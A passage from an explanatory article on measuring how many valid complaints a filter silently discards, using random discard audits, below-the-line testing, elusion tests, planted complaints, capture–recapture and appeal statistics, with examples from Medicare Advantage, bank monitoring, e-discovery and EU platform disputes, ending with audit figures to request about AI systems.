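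Still, ten valid reports in 500 mean that the band almost certainly contains at least 47 valid objections, so recall can't be much above 63%. Showing that a filter loses many valid objections takes far less work than showing that it loses few.

Severe complaints deserve a separate group. If only 100 muted reports a month mention urgent medical care, reviewers can read all of them instead of estimating from a sample.

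### An audit of refused treatments

American health insurance provides a good example of this design. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before treatment. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an audit of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019.

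The auditors, who work for the US health department's inspector general, drew a random sample and had 247 refusals left after removing ineligible cases. They sampled proportionally fewer from the biggest insurers to avoid burdening them with requests for files. Each sampled refusal from the two biggest insurers therefore represented about 104 refusals, and each from the nine smallest represented about 21.

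The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 1,631 requests in one week. They were strict about medical need, counting a treatment as necessary only if three doctors agreed. One doctor's opinion that it was unnecessary was enough to count the refusal as correct. On the other hand, some insurers had applied extra clinical criteria, and the auditors couldn't always tell whether the regulator would allow them.

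The audit also covered refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. When the auditors asked for the file on one refused payment of $108, the insurer discovered a programming error that may have affected 163 other payment requests. One small claim in a random sample could reveal the travel insurer's date fault in the same way.

A sample of 247 was large enough because more than one refusal in eight was wrong. Only one in 831 of the travel insurer's muted reports is valid, so an audit of the same size would usually find no valid reports.

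### Below-the-line testing in banks

Banks that monitor transactions for money laundering use a similar check called below-the-line testing. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* describes it as lowering an alert threshold in a test environment and measuring the output. The guidance recommends that larger institutions consider both this test and the opposite one, raising the threshold, partly to reduce false alarms. A bank can therefore use such tests to justify muting more alerts, as well as to find what it has missed.

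U.S. Bank tested only transactions just below the thresholds, so the 50% that proved reportable can't be applied to everything the bank had muted. Still, the bank had muted thousands of suspicious transactions, according to FinCEN.

A test of reports that scored just below the threshold can also miss reports that a pipeline mutes for other reasons. Ncontracts, a compliance company, says that U.S. Bank's system raised no new alert on an account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. Some of those transactions may have scored far above the threshold. If the insurer has a rule that closes repeat complaints from the same customer, it needs to sample those complaints separately.

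The Justice Department also faulted the bank for not independently validating its monitoring system. That is a reason for the insurer to have someone outside the claims team choose the sample and keep the results.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use software to find them. To check what the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. They call this an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that these tests are joining or replacing older checks. One reason is that estimating recall, the share of all relevant documents that were found, takes very large samples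 when relevant documents are rare.

A low elusion rate doesn't imply high recall. The insurer's elusion rate at the strict threshold is only 0.12%, but the filter mutes 60% of the valid objections. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for legal review software, describes one test that calculates only the elusion rate and another that samples all documents and also estimates recall. The manual recommends the second test to anyone who isn't sure which to choose.

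Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the result. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that using an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. Suppose the insurer's reviewers uphold 56 of the 80 valid objections among the alerts, or 70%. If the insurer counts only those 56 and the 120 in the muted pile as valid, it gets a recall of 56 ÷ 176, or 32%. The correct figure is 56 ÷ 200, or 28%, because reviewers wrongly dismissed another 24 valid objections. Grossman and Cormack, who study legal document review, call the recall of a whole review effort "end-to-end recall".

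Auditors' expectations can also bias the results. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) argues that recall estimates are valid only if they rest on independent judgements of relevance, a condition that lawyers seldom meet. It proposes mixing blind assessments into the ordinary review. The insurer could do this by adding muted reports to the normal queue unmarked, since a reviewer who knows that the filter rejected a message may not bother to open the receipt.

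Courts sometimes order these tests. In a patent dispute over cooling fans worn around the neck, an order quoted by FindLaw required the company Deal Genius to redo part of its email search and then run an elusion test. The company handed over 54 documents, and the two sides then argued about the test. The law firm Sidley says the test covers both the documents that matched no search term and those that matched but that the company judged irrelevant. The insurer's equivalents are the reports that the filter muted and the alerts that reviewers dismissed.

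### Planting complaints to measure recall

The insurer can write valid complaints and plant them in the pipeline instead of searching for rare real ones. If it plants *m* complaints and *k* become alerts, estimated recall is *k* ÷ *m*. With 40 alerts from 100 planted complaints, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. That interval is much narrower than the one from reading 2,500 muted reports, and reviewers have to read only 40 extra alerts. Someone also has to prepare a test claim and a receipt for each complaint.

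Planted complaints may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the test could overstate the filter's recall. Suppose half of the real valid objections concern familiar faults, of which the filter catches 60%, and half concern new faults, of which it catches 20%. Its true recall is 40%, but if staff plant only complaints about familiar faults, they will measure 60%. The insurer should copy the wording of real complaints, including short and angry ones, and take many of them from discard audits, appeals and the separate route, not only from complaints the filter has already caught.

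Many airports use their planted images of weapons to measure how well security officers detect threats, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. Reliable measurement requires many images that represent the full range of threats. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which officers' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster and faster. The insurer could look for a similar decline in its reviewers.

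These images test only the officers and don't measure what happens before a bag reaches the scanner. The insurer should plant some complaints at the start of the pipeline and others directly in the reviewers' queue. If 40% of the complaints planted at the start become alerts, and reviewers uphold 70% of those planted in their queue, end-to-end recall is about 28%.

Somebody also has to collect the test results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trains and tests its officers. In every year examined, some airports failed to send their planted-image results to the national database, although the agency's policy required it, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. The incomplete data limited what the TSA could learn for its training.

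### Comparing two channels

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture–recapture, can estimate the total number of valid objections if objections can reach the insurer in two ways.

Suppose some customers who write to the insurer also phone, and a reviewer checks every phone complaint without using the filter. In one month the filter catches 80 valid objections. The phone reviewer finds 30 valid objections from people who also wrote, and the filter had caught 12 of those 30. The estimated total is:

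*N* = (80 × 30) ÷ 12 = 200

The filter caught 12 of the 30 valid objections that the phone reviewer found, or 40%, so the method assumes it caught 40% of the others too. A common correction for small numbers, (81 × 31) ÷ 13 − 1, gives an estimated total of 192 valid objections. With only 30 objections from the phone review, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 23% to 59%.

The method works only if the two channels are independent, meaning that the filter is equally likely to catch an objection whether or not the person also phones. This is often false. If people who phone also tend to write clearer messages, the filter might catch 20 of the 30, and the insurer would estimate 120 valid objections and a recall of 67%. If people phone mainly because they received the standard rejection letter, the filter might have caught only three, and the insurer would estimate 800 valid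 objections and a recall of 10%.

The insurer can reduce the second problem by counting only calls made before it answered the written complaint. It could avoid both problems by rechecking a random sample of refused claims, since the selection wouldn't depend on how customers write. But wrongly refused claims that also led to an objection are rare, so this would take about as much work as a discard audit. Neither channel helps to count people who never complain.

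### How often appeals succeed

Appeals take less work to count because an organisation already has to decide them. Successful ones show that some refusals were wrong, but the success rate is easy to misread.

Under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can appeal a platform's decision to the platform itself or to an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

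The largest caseload with a full breakdown covers April 2025 to March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the independent bodies, gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Decided for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 |

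The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Including default decisions, where the platform supplied no file, would raise the figure to 88%, but a missing file doesn't prove that the platform was wrong. The 59% may also be unrepresentative, because platforms may not supply files at random. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. If platforms found it easier to supply content for clear violations, the true overturn rate would be higher.

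The same distinction matters at User Rights, a German dispute body. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on the merits. Some of the writers work at User Rights.

A falling success rate is also ambiguous. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a European Parliament member's question to the Commission, cites HateAid's tests of how platforms handle complaints. HateAid's internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The platforms might have made fewer mistakes, or they might have become less willing to correct them. HateAid also found that only 57% of the illegal content it reported came down after it had used every remedy, which makes the first explanation less likely.

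Figures are available for both refusals and appeals in American health insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of official data by a health policy organisation, counts 4.1 million full or partial refusals. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed.

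Insurers had to publish their own figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives average reversal rates on appeal of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (which covers people on low incomes) and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80.7%. Insurers don't have to report how many appeals they received, so a reversal rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

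Appeal rules also affect the rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this may make those insurers review appeals more carefully.

### Why people who appeal are not a random sample

In 2024, people appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all refusals. Based on these figures alone, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Even the 9% is uncertain, because some patients won by sending in a document missing from the original request.

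People are more likely to appeal if they have strong evidence, a doctor who will help, or a lot at stake. They are less likely to appeal if they are very ill, don't know that they can, or can pay for the treatment themselves. Only some of these reasons relate to whether the refusal was wrong, so the success rate among people who appeal could be higher or lower than it would be for everyone else.

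Refusals of care in nursing facilities and long-term care hospitals show how misleading the success rate can be. The figures cover refusals by 19 insurers in June 2024. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives the figures for nursing facilities. For long-term care hospitals, the same office's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives the reversal rate, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives the share of refusals that people appealed.

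| Care that the insurer refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The insurers reversed a similar share of all refusals in both groups, although a 95% success rate on appeal looks far worse for them than a 36% rate. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed about nursing facilities. The figures aren't enough to confirm this, because the patients and the rules also differ.

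The 2019 audit is more informative because it sampled refusals whether or not anyone had appealed. Insurers refused an estimated 1,631 requests that met the rules, and reversed only 343 (21%) of those refusals within three months, mostly after appeals. In the sample, every wrongly refused patient who appealed won, but about four fifths of the wrong refusals were still in force after three months. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the 21% is approximate.

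Appeals are most useful to the travel insurer as a source of examples. If ten customers a month go to the ombudsman and eight win, the insurer has eight confirmed mistakes to investigate, but it can't work out from them that the filter muted 120 valid objections. People whose complaints were closed by a filter may be especially unlikely to appeal, because the standard letter makes it look as if somebody considered their case.

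### Measurements on AI systems

The platform disputes are partly about AI, since platforms use software for much of their moderation. But the reversal rates combine decisions by software and by people, and they cover disputes over posts and accounts, not complaints about an AI system.

Rowe and colleagues' study of Reddit posts about harm from AI comes closer. They read 50 rejected posts and found one account of harm that the filter had missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6% for the share of misses. Across roughly 5.1 million rejected posts, that means between about 2,600 and 540,000 missed accounts. If 70% of the kept posts were accounts of harm, the filter caught between about 43% and 99% of all such accounts. Unlike theirs, a company's complaint filter also has to keep a queue short.

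An AI company could publish a much better audit in two sentences: "In May we muted 99,720 reports about our system. Independent reviewers read 2,500 of them, chosen at random, and upheld three." Readers could then calculate the interval themselves.

### Figures an auditor should request

- The number of reports that arrived, that each rule or filter muted, that reached a reviewer and that the reviewer upheld, for each month and each version of the AI system.
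- For each way of muting reports, the number that auditors read, how they chose them, how many were valid, and the weighted estimate with its confidence interval.
- The number of planted complaints that became alerts and the number that reviewers upheld, by type of fault and language.
- The number of valid objections that arrived through another channel, and how many of those the filter had muted.
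- The number of decisions that people could have appealed, the number they did appeal, and the results, with defaults listed separately.
- Any audit that the organisation stopped or reduced, with the last results and the name of the person who decided.
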